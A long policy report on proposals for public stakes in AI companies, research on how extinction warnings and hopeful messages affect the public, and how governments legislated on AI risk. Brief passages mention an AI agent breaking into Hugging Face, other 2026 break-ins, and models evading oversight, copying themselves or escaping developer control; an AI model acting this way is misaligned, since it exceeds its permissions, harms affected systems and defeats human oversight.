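A public stake in companies resembles a tax. The federal government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits. Taking another 10% would raise about as much as owning a tenth of the companies and receiving a tenth of their profits. But shares can also carry votes, and they can become valuable years before a company makes a profit.

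Companies can also promise to share a windfall. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", a binding commitment to give away part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. They wanted companies to sign early, while a windfall was unlikely and the promise therefore seemed cheap.

### Trump, Sanders and Altman on public ownership

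Transformer reported that in early June 2026 senior Trump administration officials discussed acquiring stakes in the major AI companies, and that Altman suggested OpenAI could give the government shares voluntarily. Trump liked the idea of a stake that would benefit the American people and thought it would make them like AI better, according to Hale (2026) in *'It would make 'em rich'*.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a far more drastic plan on 18 June. Under his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50%, in shares. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* explains that the tax would apply to the companies' stock, not their profits. The companies would pay no cash, but an investor who owned a tenth of one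 would in effect own a twentieth afterwards.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the rest of the plan. Companies that combine AI with other businesses would have to separate them. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that hurt Americans. The fund would start by paying everyone in the country a little over $1,000 a year.

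Sanders argues that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so the public should share the wealth it creates, as Alaskans and Norwegians share oil wealth through public funds. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind those funds. Oil often lies under public land and can't move abroad, whereas private investors paid to build AI models. Sanders can reasonably answer that the companies used books and websites without paying most of the people who wrote them. That justifies some public claim, but it doesn't show that the public's share should be half.

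In July Altman floated a much smaller version, in which the leading AI companies would give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

Trump and Sanders therefore agree that Americans should own part of the AI industry directly. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) made the same observation in June. The idea may also be popular. Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) reports a survey in which 69% supported forcing AI companies to hand half their stock to a public fund. But Trump talks about a partnership that makes people rich, while Sanders also wants the power to slow AI down, and that disagreement would matter as soon as the fund had to cast a vote.

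### What a fund could pay

Suppose a public fund owns 10% of companies that together make $1 trillion in profit a year, giving it a claim on $100 billion. If the fund pays out the whole amount equally to 340 million people, each gets about $290.

| Public stake | Companies' yearly profit | Fund's claim | Payment per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $294 |
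| 50% | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $1,471 |
| 10% | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | $2,941 |
| 50% | $10 trillion | $5 trillion | $14,706 |

Paying everyone in the United States $15,000 a year, a little below the poverty line for someone who lives alone, would cost $5.1 trillion a year. A fund with a 10% stake could cover that only if the companies made $51 trillion in annual profit, far more than the American economy now produces. Even a 50% stake would require profits of about $10 trillion. The "citizen's dividend" in the AI Futures Project's Plan A starts at $25,000, which would cost $8.5 trillion a year.

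These payments also assume that companies distribute all their profits and keep nothing to invest. Sanders's $1,000 comes from 5% of a $7 trillion fund, or $350 billion. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay shareholders $700 billion in total. If they paid less, the fund would have to sell shares every year to make up the difference.

His office also states that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if they fell in value, the fund would shrink and so would the cheques.

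A modest fund could still do a lot for fewer people. The same $100 billion would pay $40,000 a year to 2.5 million people who had lost their jobs. But officials would have to decide who had lost a job to AI, and they would probably miss graduates who were never hired. A universal payment avoids that problem, but it would require larger AI profits than any industry has ever earned.

### Investment, and the government as owner

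Investors put money into AI because they expect to keep most of what it earns. A tax on profits already made does little to discourage them, but they may fear that a "one-time" tax will be repeated. Fortune (2026) reports that the Sanders bill would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. If the rule also covered companies that reached this size later, a founder whose company had $190 million in sales would have a strong reason to stop growing, split the company or move it abroad.

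A tax on profits above a normal return would avoid the threshold and leave ordinary investments alone. Alternatively, the government could buy shares at the market price, which would cost investors nothing but expose taxpayers to losses in a crash. People who think AI is advancing too fast may see slower investment as a benefit, but it would probably also lower profits, so they couldn't count on the fund for much money.

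Part-ownership would also give the government an interest in the companies' success. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a state stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable. A government that owned 5% of a company would lose money by restricting that company's best model, and voters who received a yearly cheque might resist a pause. Sanders expects part-ownership to restrain the companies instead, because the commissioners in his plan could vote to block reckless decisions.

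Both outcomes are possible, and the size of the stake matters. Altman's 5% would give the government some income and a reason to protect the industry, but very little control. Sanders's 50% would give it real control, and the Washington Examiner warns in *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* about how much of that control the seven commissioners would hold. A president who wanted to misuse AI would have an obvious reason to choose commissioners who would allow it. Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that critics of public stakes overlook their benefits to civic life. Those benefits would depend on keeping the commissioners answerable to the public.

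### Income without bargaining power

Work gives people colleagues, skills and a place in their community, and money does not replace any of these. It also gives them some political power, because workers can strike. Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap is based on the worry that workers will lose that power.

Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund every year since 1982, which suggests that voters will defend a payment everyone receives. Even so, the governor cut it by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Giving people shares in their own names would protect them better, since taking someone's property is usually harder than cutting a budget. But poor people might have to sell their shares quickly, and after a generation ownership could be as concentrated as before.

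Jacobin's *Profits Are Soaring. Workers’ Share of Income Is Sinking* (2026) favours rebuilding the labour movement so workers can win a larger share of income directly. Unions would preserve workers' standing and power, and would be most useful while employers still need people.

Redistribution can still help people who lose their jobs. They need money for rent whether or not anyone can restore the status their jobs gave them. Regular payments could also make it easier to refuse bad work or to retrain.

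### Can anyone hold companies to their promises?

OpenAI has changed its promise about who gets its profits. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Joshua Achiam claimed in June 2026 that the public therefore already owned about 26% of OpenAI, and many people objected.

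The foundation can fund useful work, but members of the public can't vote its shares, sell them or demand a dividend. Transformer reports that one of the foundation's programmes will grant more than $130 million to projects such as pandemic preparedness, which works out to about 38 cents per American.

A company can make its promise more credible by giving shares now to an owner it doesn't control, rather than pledging profits it may earn later. Altman's 5% would therefore be a firmer commitment than a windfall pledge, provided the companies transferred the shares. A contract that outsiders can enforce in court would also make the promise more credible.

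### People outside the countries that own AI

If AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, it is hard to see why only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people, should receive the dividend. Dividing the example's $100 billion among all eight billion people would give each person $12.50 a year. That would matter to someone living on a dollar or two a day, but it would not replace anyone's livelihood.

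Other governments could tax AI services sold to their residents. That might raise prices, and the United States might retaliate with tariffs. The tax would also bring in little where few people can afford AI. A country whose call centres lost their foreign customers to AI could be left with unemployed workers and almost nothing to tax, because the profits would appear abroad.

Countries can also buy shares in AI companies. Norway's oil fund invests in companies around the world, so Norwegians can share in AI profits without building a leading model. Countries without savings to invest would need AI's owners, or the governments that tax those owners, to pay people abroad who can't vote in those governments' elections and own no shares in the companies. Neither Sanders's bill nor Altman's 5% would require such payments.

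## How warnings and hopeful messages affect the public

Campaigners disagree about how to win political support for a halt to superintelligence, a tax system that favours hiring and a public stake in AI companies. Some think people will act only once they hear plainly that AI could kill them. Critics reply that such warnings distract from the harm AI already does. Others think fear paralyses people and that they would respond better to hope. Researchers have tested parts of these claims on more than 20,000 people, mostly by having them read short texts and answer a questionnaire.

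### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

If the crowding-out hypothesis holds for individuals, someone who has just read about extinction should care less about biased software or lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested for this effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

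In each of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, one group saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group saw headlines about immediate harms, a third saw headlines about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was within ten years, or how much it would matter if it happened.

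The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms mostly didn't fall, although the crowding-out hypothesis implies that they should have.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | February | May | June |
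|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| AI could cause them (1–10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 |
| Likely within ten years (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. It is the only sign of crowding out, in which reading about human extinction might make a problem such as a biased hiring program seem less serious. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce the fall. Judging from its p-values, a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales is unlikely.

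*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, cites the study as evidence that worries about AI tend to add to each other. The February result fits that view, but the other increases are too uncertain to add much support. The commentary also notes that Hoes had called the fear of extinction "sci-fi doom" on social media, so she probably wasn't hoping to vindicate the people who have that fear.

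These experiments make it unlikely that reading an extinction warning shifts a person's concern away from present harms, at least straight afterwards. They can't show the effect of years of warnings. All the participants, including the control group, had also lived through the extinction headlines of 2023. If those headlines had already made everyone a little less concerned about present harms, all four groups would have started from the same lower level, and comparing them would not have revealed the change.

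Headline experiments also can't test the critics' stronger argument, which is about how newspapers, funders and officials divide their limited attention and money. Hoes made a more cautious claim than the one in the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. Morris still thinks stories of doom may take attention from AI's effects on people's health and relationships, but she hasn't tested this.

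### Worry and priority in opinion polls

A poll can make the public look alarmed about extinction or barely interested in it, depending on the question. Several pollsters have asked people whether they agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", the exact wording that AI scientists and company heads signed in 2023. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites that poll and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, of whom only about 40% agreed.

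The sentence also places extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". People can therefore agree with it without putting AI ahead of anything else or giving up anything for it. In the Rethink Priorities research, 36% of those who disagreed said that other problems mattered more, which was the most common reason. Many of them mentioned climate change.

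People give AI much less priority when they have to rank it against other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, yet around 60% said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which ran the survey and wants to mobilise the public on AI risk.

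In Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment, people rated the impact of AI's existential risks about as high as that of its immediate harms, but thought the existential risks were much less likely. Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible but improbable may tell a pollster that it worries them and still vote based on food prices.

Polls about work also need careful reading. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. But in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,200 American workers, only 32% expected AI to lead to fewer job opportunities for themselves in the long run. The two groups answered different questions, and people more readily worry about an outcome than predict it. Still, the gap suggests that many people fear for the country's jobs more than for their own.

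An October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults found a similar gap (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). While 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, 34.7% thought it was that risky for the average American.

### What happens when a politician talks about AI and jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compared fear and hope directly. In October and early November 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy received either a statement by an invented politician or no statement.

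The optimistic politician expected higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one expected worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. In a balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they gave it far more attention than most voters give a speech.

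Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed these shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
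| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

Warnings increased people's desire for government action but didn't make them more willing to act themselves. Hopeful messages reduced both that desire and people's willingness to act. The balanced statement increased people's desire for government action but made them less willing to ask for it.

About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3%, or some 340 people, signed one on Change.org. Just over half of those who signed chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't match these signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment shows how each statement affected people's intention to sign, but not how it affected actual signing.

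The pessimistic statement also raised support for redistribution only slightly, as did the optimistic and balanced statements. Redistribution here covered minimum wages, universal income, unemployment benefits and lower taxes on labour. But readers of the pessimistic statement supported a tax on robots more than readers of the optimistic one did. The optimistic and balanced statements each raised support for innovation tax credits by more than three points.

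In general, the statements moved people towards the middle. Hearing an optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were already pessimistic, and the two gloomier statements increased concern about jobs mostly among optimists. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have been slow to campaign on AI, since a party that wants to motivate its own supporters gains little from a message that mainly changes its opponents' minds.

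When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect of the statements on policy views. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government in the meantime may have hidden a small effect. A warning whose effect fades within two months can still matter if people hear it every week, but participants saw the statements only once, so the study can't show what repetition does.

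Campaigners often try to add urgency by saying the danger is close. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of such claims in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Different groups of Americans read that experts expected AI able to replace workers such as software engineers, teachers and nurses to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no forecast. People given the earlier dates worried slightly more, but their views on government safety nets didn't change significantly. Menon told UC Merced that Americans' beliefs about the risks of automation are "stubborn". The same forecast might have a different effect now that 2026 has arrived and far more people have used AI at work.

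### Extinction against jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction warnings directly with other warnings. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four short messages and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which was the least. They drew the sets at random from 18 messages, three on each of six themes.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

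They offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. For example, a parent can easily imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot, but few people can picture a superintelligence taking over the world except as a scene from a film.

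Trippenbach, Scala and their co-authors at the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, take the risk of extinction seriously and want policies to prevent it. The result is somewhat more credible because they had little reason to hope that this message would do badly, though they do recommend a strategy based on it.

The method shows only which messages people prefer, and a message that ranks last may still persuade. The study had no control group, so nobody knows whether any of the 18 messages would change people's views or lead them to call a politician. With only three messages per theme, one odd sentence can also lower a theme's average. This happened with the mental health theme, where respondents disliked a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

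The focus groups suggest that campaigns about jobs may also struggle to build a movement for steering AI or sharing its gains. Participants cared a great deal about work, but they seldom connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This fits Battiston and colleagues' finding that a warning about jobs increases demand for government action without making people more willing to sign a petition.

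### Making a distant danger believable

If extinction fails to move people because it feels remote, making it feel closer might help. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this with two other risks that most people never think about, cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites. Participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives in a future where the risk had come true. The system supplied concrete details, and participants added their own perspective and feelings.

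Writing the story made both risks feel closer than reading an ordinary short scenario did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on policy attitudes varied more, from 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security to only 0.16 for science funding. The effect on science funding was not significant when the comparison was with people who wrote about something unrelated. A risk can therefore come to feel closer without much change in what people want done about it, so a vivid story about extinction might worry many readers but persuade few of them to support a treaty.

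Soares believes in warning people bluntly about the danger, and in March 2026 he measured the effect at a Harvard event. He spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with objections collected from colleagues, before the audience joined in. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked people to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

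Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though most of them (54) didn't change their answer. Estimates changed most among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them gave a higher figure afterwards, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

This is weak evidence for blunt messaging. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about everyone dying and already put the risk at about 50%. The results leave out half of the roughly 180 attendees, one of the two researchers gave the talk, and there was no gentler talk for comparison. The study does suggest that an hour of argument can shift the views of interested newcomers, but that is a much longer and more demanding message than five headlines.

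Real events may persuade people more than arguments do. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found the first script, which relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's agent breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them.

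The firm also made other changes between the rounds. The new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users hadn't believed about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Participants weren't randomly assigned, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the break-in. Engagious names no sponsor, but it calls the techno-optimist script it tested the "opposition" script, so the research clearly served a campaign for regulation. Participants doubted many of that script's promises about longer lives, food and growth, and didn't accept that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children.

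In the first round, participants supported six specific policies, such as incident reporting and a way to shut AI down in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked these measures better than "more regulation" in general. This support may matter more to campaigners than the dramatic change in the second round, because those who want tests and incident reports may not need to convince the public that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban, probably do, because it is hard to see why anyone would accept the sacrifices a ban would require to avoid a smaller danger.

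Morris worries that stories of doom could also inspire violence, and cites an attacker who targeted Altman's home in early 2026 and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. One case is not evidence of how most people respond to a warning, but a survey of a few thousand people would almost certainly miss an effect this rare, so reassuring average results don't rule it out.

### What health and climate campaigns can teach

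Campaigners sometimes look to health research for advice. In efforts at prevention, such as getting people to quit smoking, messages about the benefits of a healthy choice have worked somewhat better than messages about the harm of an unhealthy one. That might seem to favour hopeful messages over warnings for AI too.

A smoker persuaded by the promise of healthier lungs can quit alone, but nobody can adopt an AI treaty or a robot tax alone, and one person's signature will rarely decide the matter. People also agree on what a smoker gains by quitting, whereas a hopeful message about AI can support opposite policies. Andreessen would use the promise of new cures to argue for fewer rules, while the AI Futures Project uses it to argue for a pause that makes the cures safe to pursue.

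Hope about the technology may affect the public differently from hope about what people can do. The optimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment was mostly about the technology, which may explain why its readers saw less need for politicians. A message that a particular law would work might have a very different effect. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to serve the public.

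Climate change is a closer comparison because it also requires collective action against a danger that many people find remote. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* as a film that made the public care more about its subject. They also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, which seems to contradict their view that people turn away from extinction. They argue that the danger wasn't abstract to its viewers, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many of whom had lived through the bombing of cities.

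Climate campaigners can likewise point to temperature records and flooded towns. People who warn of extinction from AI have nothing comparable, since the break-ins of 2026 killed nobody. An account of one real break-in may still have worked on Engagious's focus groups because it, too, described something that had already happened.

### Anthropic's "Hope in Hard Questions"

An Anthropic advertisement from July 2026 combined fear and hope. The agency Mother made the film, as Hall reports in *Mother’s new Anthropic ad* (2026). According to Sina's *Anthropic用提问定义AI责任* (2026), it draws on the concerns of more than 120,000 people around the world.

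Little in Anthropic's ad is hopeful apart from its title. *Найновіша реклама Anthropic лякає людей* (Сизов, 2026) describes an opening shot of a burning house, followed by still pictures of a crowd under facial recognition, a homeless person asleep in the street, miners at work and rows of gravestones, while voices ask whether anyone can trust AI and who will slow or stop it if necessary. The ad follows a familiar marketing approach, in which a company acknowledges the harm its industry does so that it looks best able to prevent it.

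Altman posted that he had thought the film was satire and kept checking whether the account was fake. Other critics, many of whom seemed to work in technology, objected to the gravestones, which looked like those at Arlington National Cemetery. Landymore (2026) gave his interpretation of the film in his headline, *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*.

This evidence is anecdotal. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and people who post about an advertisement are rarely typical of those who watch it. Viewers who felt reassured or indifferent had no reason to post.

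Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* might justify mixing hope and alarm. It describes interviews that an AI system held with Claude users in 159 countries, and concludes that the two tend to exist together in the same person. The interviewees were customers who agreed to be interviewed by the company's own product, so they can't represent the public. Even if most people do feel both, a film that evokes both could leave them reassured, angry or confused. To find out, Anthropic would have to show the film to a random half of a large sample and compare the two halves' views, preferably again a few months later.

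## What governments did under each framing

Researchers can't test framings on governments as they can on readers, by showing one group a warning and another a promise. They have to rely on speeches, declarations and laws. Repeating a framing's language proves little, because officials can do so without acting on it. A text that adopts the framing's remedy is better evidence. Showing that the framing made the difference also requires knowing what the government would have done anyway, and a plan that predates the warning is usually evidence that the warning didn't cause it.

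In her *2023 State of the Union Address*, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the one-sentence extinction statement to the European Parliament, less than four months after its release. She then set out a programme that combined the EU's AI Act, a global expert panel like the one on climate change, and help for innovation, including opening Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups.

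The warning can't have caused the AI Act, because the Commission had already proposed the Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as hiring, policing and credit scoring. Giving start-ups more computing power is close to the opposite of what most people who fear extinction want. The panel fits the warning better, though von der Leyen also wanted it to study AI's benefits. The UN General Assembly set up a similar panel in August 2025.

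A later addition to the AI Act is better evidence of influence. The final law requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its preamble mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the declaration from the Bletchley summit, held a month before negotiators agreed on the Act. So concern about losing control of AI reached binding law. But committees of the European Parliament had voted for rules on such models in early May 2023, before the extinction statement, so ChatGPT's release would probably have led to some rules anyway.

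### Four summits

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first international summit on AI safety on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. No other government decision followed the warnings so closely. The day after the statement, Sunak had said that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". But he might well have done something similar without the statement, since he had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic the week before it appeared, and in April his government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI.

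Governments met at Bletchley Park that November. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the EU warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but don't mention extinction.

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces a short declaration by leaders and a longer statement by ministers. The ministers were more specific about the dangers than anyone had been at Bletchley, listing models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that might evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

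Nine months later, the Paris statement contained no thresholds. It deals mainly with access, open models, energy and jobs (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Near the end, it praises the two earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments launched there. The United States and Britain did not sign it.

Both signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, as did China. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) does not cover catastrophic risk or the most capable models, and it contains the word "voluntary" ten times.

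| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed, besides the EU | 28 | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers) | 58 | 87 |
| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", including from loss of control | "Severe risks", with thresholds to follow | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Opportunity | "Enormous global opportunities" | Innovation is one of three equal goals | Thriving innovation without market concentration | "Unprecedented potential" for growth |
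| Work | Employment appears only in a list of places where people already use AI | Retraining, and less burden on employees | One of six priorities, with a network of observatories to study jobs | Voluntary principles for reskilling and a training playbook |
| Development | Help for poorer countries to build capacity | Benefits shared equitably | Narrower digital divides | The main theme, especially affordable access |

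The summit texts suggest that the agenda changed in Paris, a year before New Delhi, since the language of catastrophe had already gone by the time Indian officials drafted their declaration. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) instead groups Paris with the earlier summits that emphasised frontier risks, and credits India with widening the agenda.

Who hosted and attended the summit probably explains much of this. New Delhi was the first of the summits to be held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*), and many of the 87 governments have no frontier models to regulate but badly want access to AI. A text that so many governments can accept also tends to be vague.

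Work took up more of the summit statements as catastrophe disappeared from them, as the crowding-out hypothesis would predict. But the signatories agreed only to study the labour market and share advice on retraining. They promised no change to taxes, employment law or the ownership of AI. The lack of stronger commitments at Paris and New Delhi suggests that talk of catastrophe wasn't the main obstacle to a stronger labour policy.

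### Washington turns to opportunity

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety." President Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day in office, and three days later he signed a new one to remove barriers to American leadership. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*.

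The framing of AI as a race with China may not have caused this change in policy. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, partly on the grounds that it imposed left-wing ideas. Any Republican president elected on that platform would probably have repealed it.

The plan also borrowed from people who want AI to help workers, promising that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". It offered companies faster permits for data centres and fewer rules, and it offered workers a research hub at the Department of Labor and encouragement to retrain. But it gave developers no new reason to build AI that complements workers, so officials adopted the framing's language without its remedy.

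Congress was less willing to remove every rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. In December Trump instead ordered federal lawyers to challenge state laws. By June 2026 the Justice Department had intervened in a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law deals with the present harms that critics of extinction warnings care about most.

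### California writes catastrophe into law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

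The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's revoked order. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, and they can't punish employees who report a serious danger.

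California would almost certainly not have passed SB 53 without people worried about catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety issued the extinction statement, and its political arm officially sponsored SB 1047, the bill whose failure led to SB 53. No earlier Californian plan contained anything similar. The law adopts only part of the remedy, though. A company writes its own safety plan and needs nobody's permission to train or release a model. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold.

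New York followed with its RAISE Act. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which would have outside auditors check whether companies follow their own safety plans. Transformer reported in June 2026 that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further by having auditors judge whether the plans are good enough. In return, states would lose the power to regulate model development for three years. The bill's sponsors divided safety campaigners, and leaders of both parties in the House showed little enthusiasm for it.

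Newsom's other decisions that autumn are a small test of the crowding-out hypothesis. Two weeks after signing SB 53, he signed a law requiring safeguards on companion chatbots, especially for children. He also vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers, because he thought it was too broad. The legislature had passed all three bills in one session, so its work on catastrophic risk evidently did not keep it from passing bills to protect children and workers.

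### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign a new executive order on frontier models on 21 May 2026, but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Several technology executives had reportedly objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), and Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, adds that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. Trump signed a narrower version in private on 2 June.

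The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It combines up to 30 days of voluntary early access for the government with a disclaimer of compulsory licensing, the mixture that Mueller found confused. Two other provisions set out how the access would work:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) leads a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and decides which are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
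- The government and the developer choose together which trusted partners get early access next, so that operators of power grids, banks and hospitals can repair their software first.

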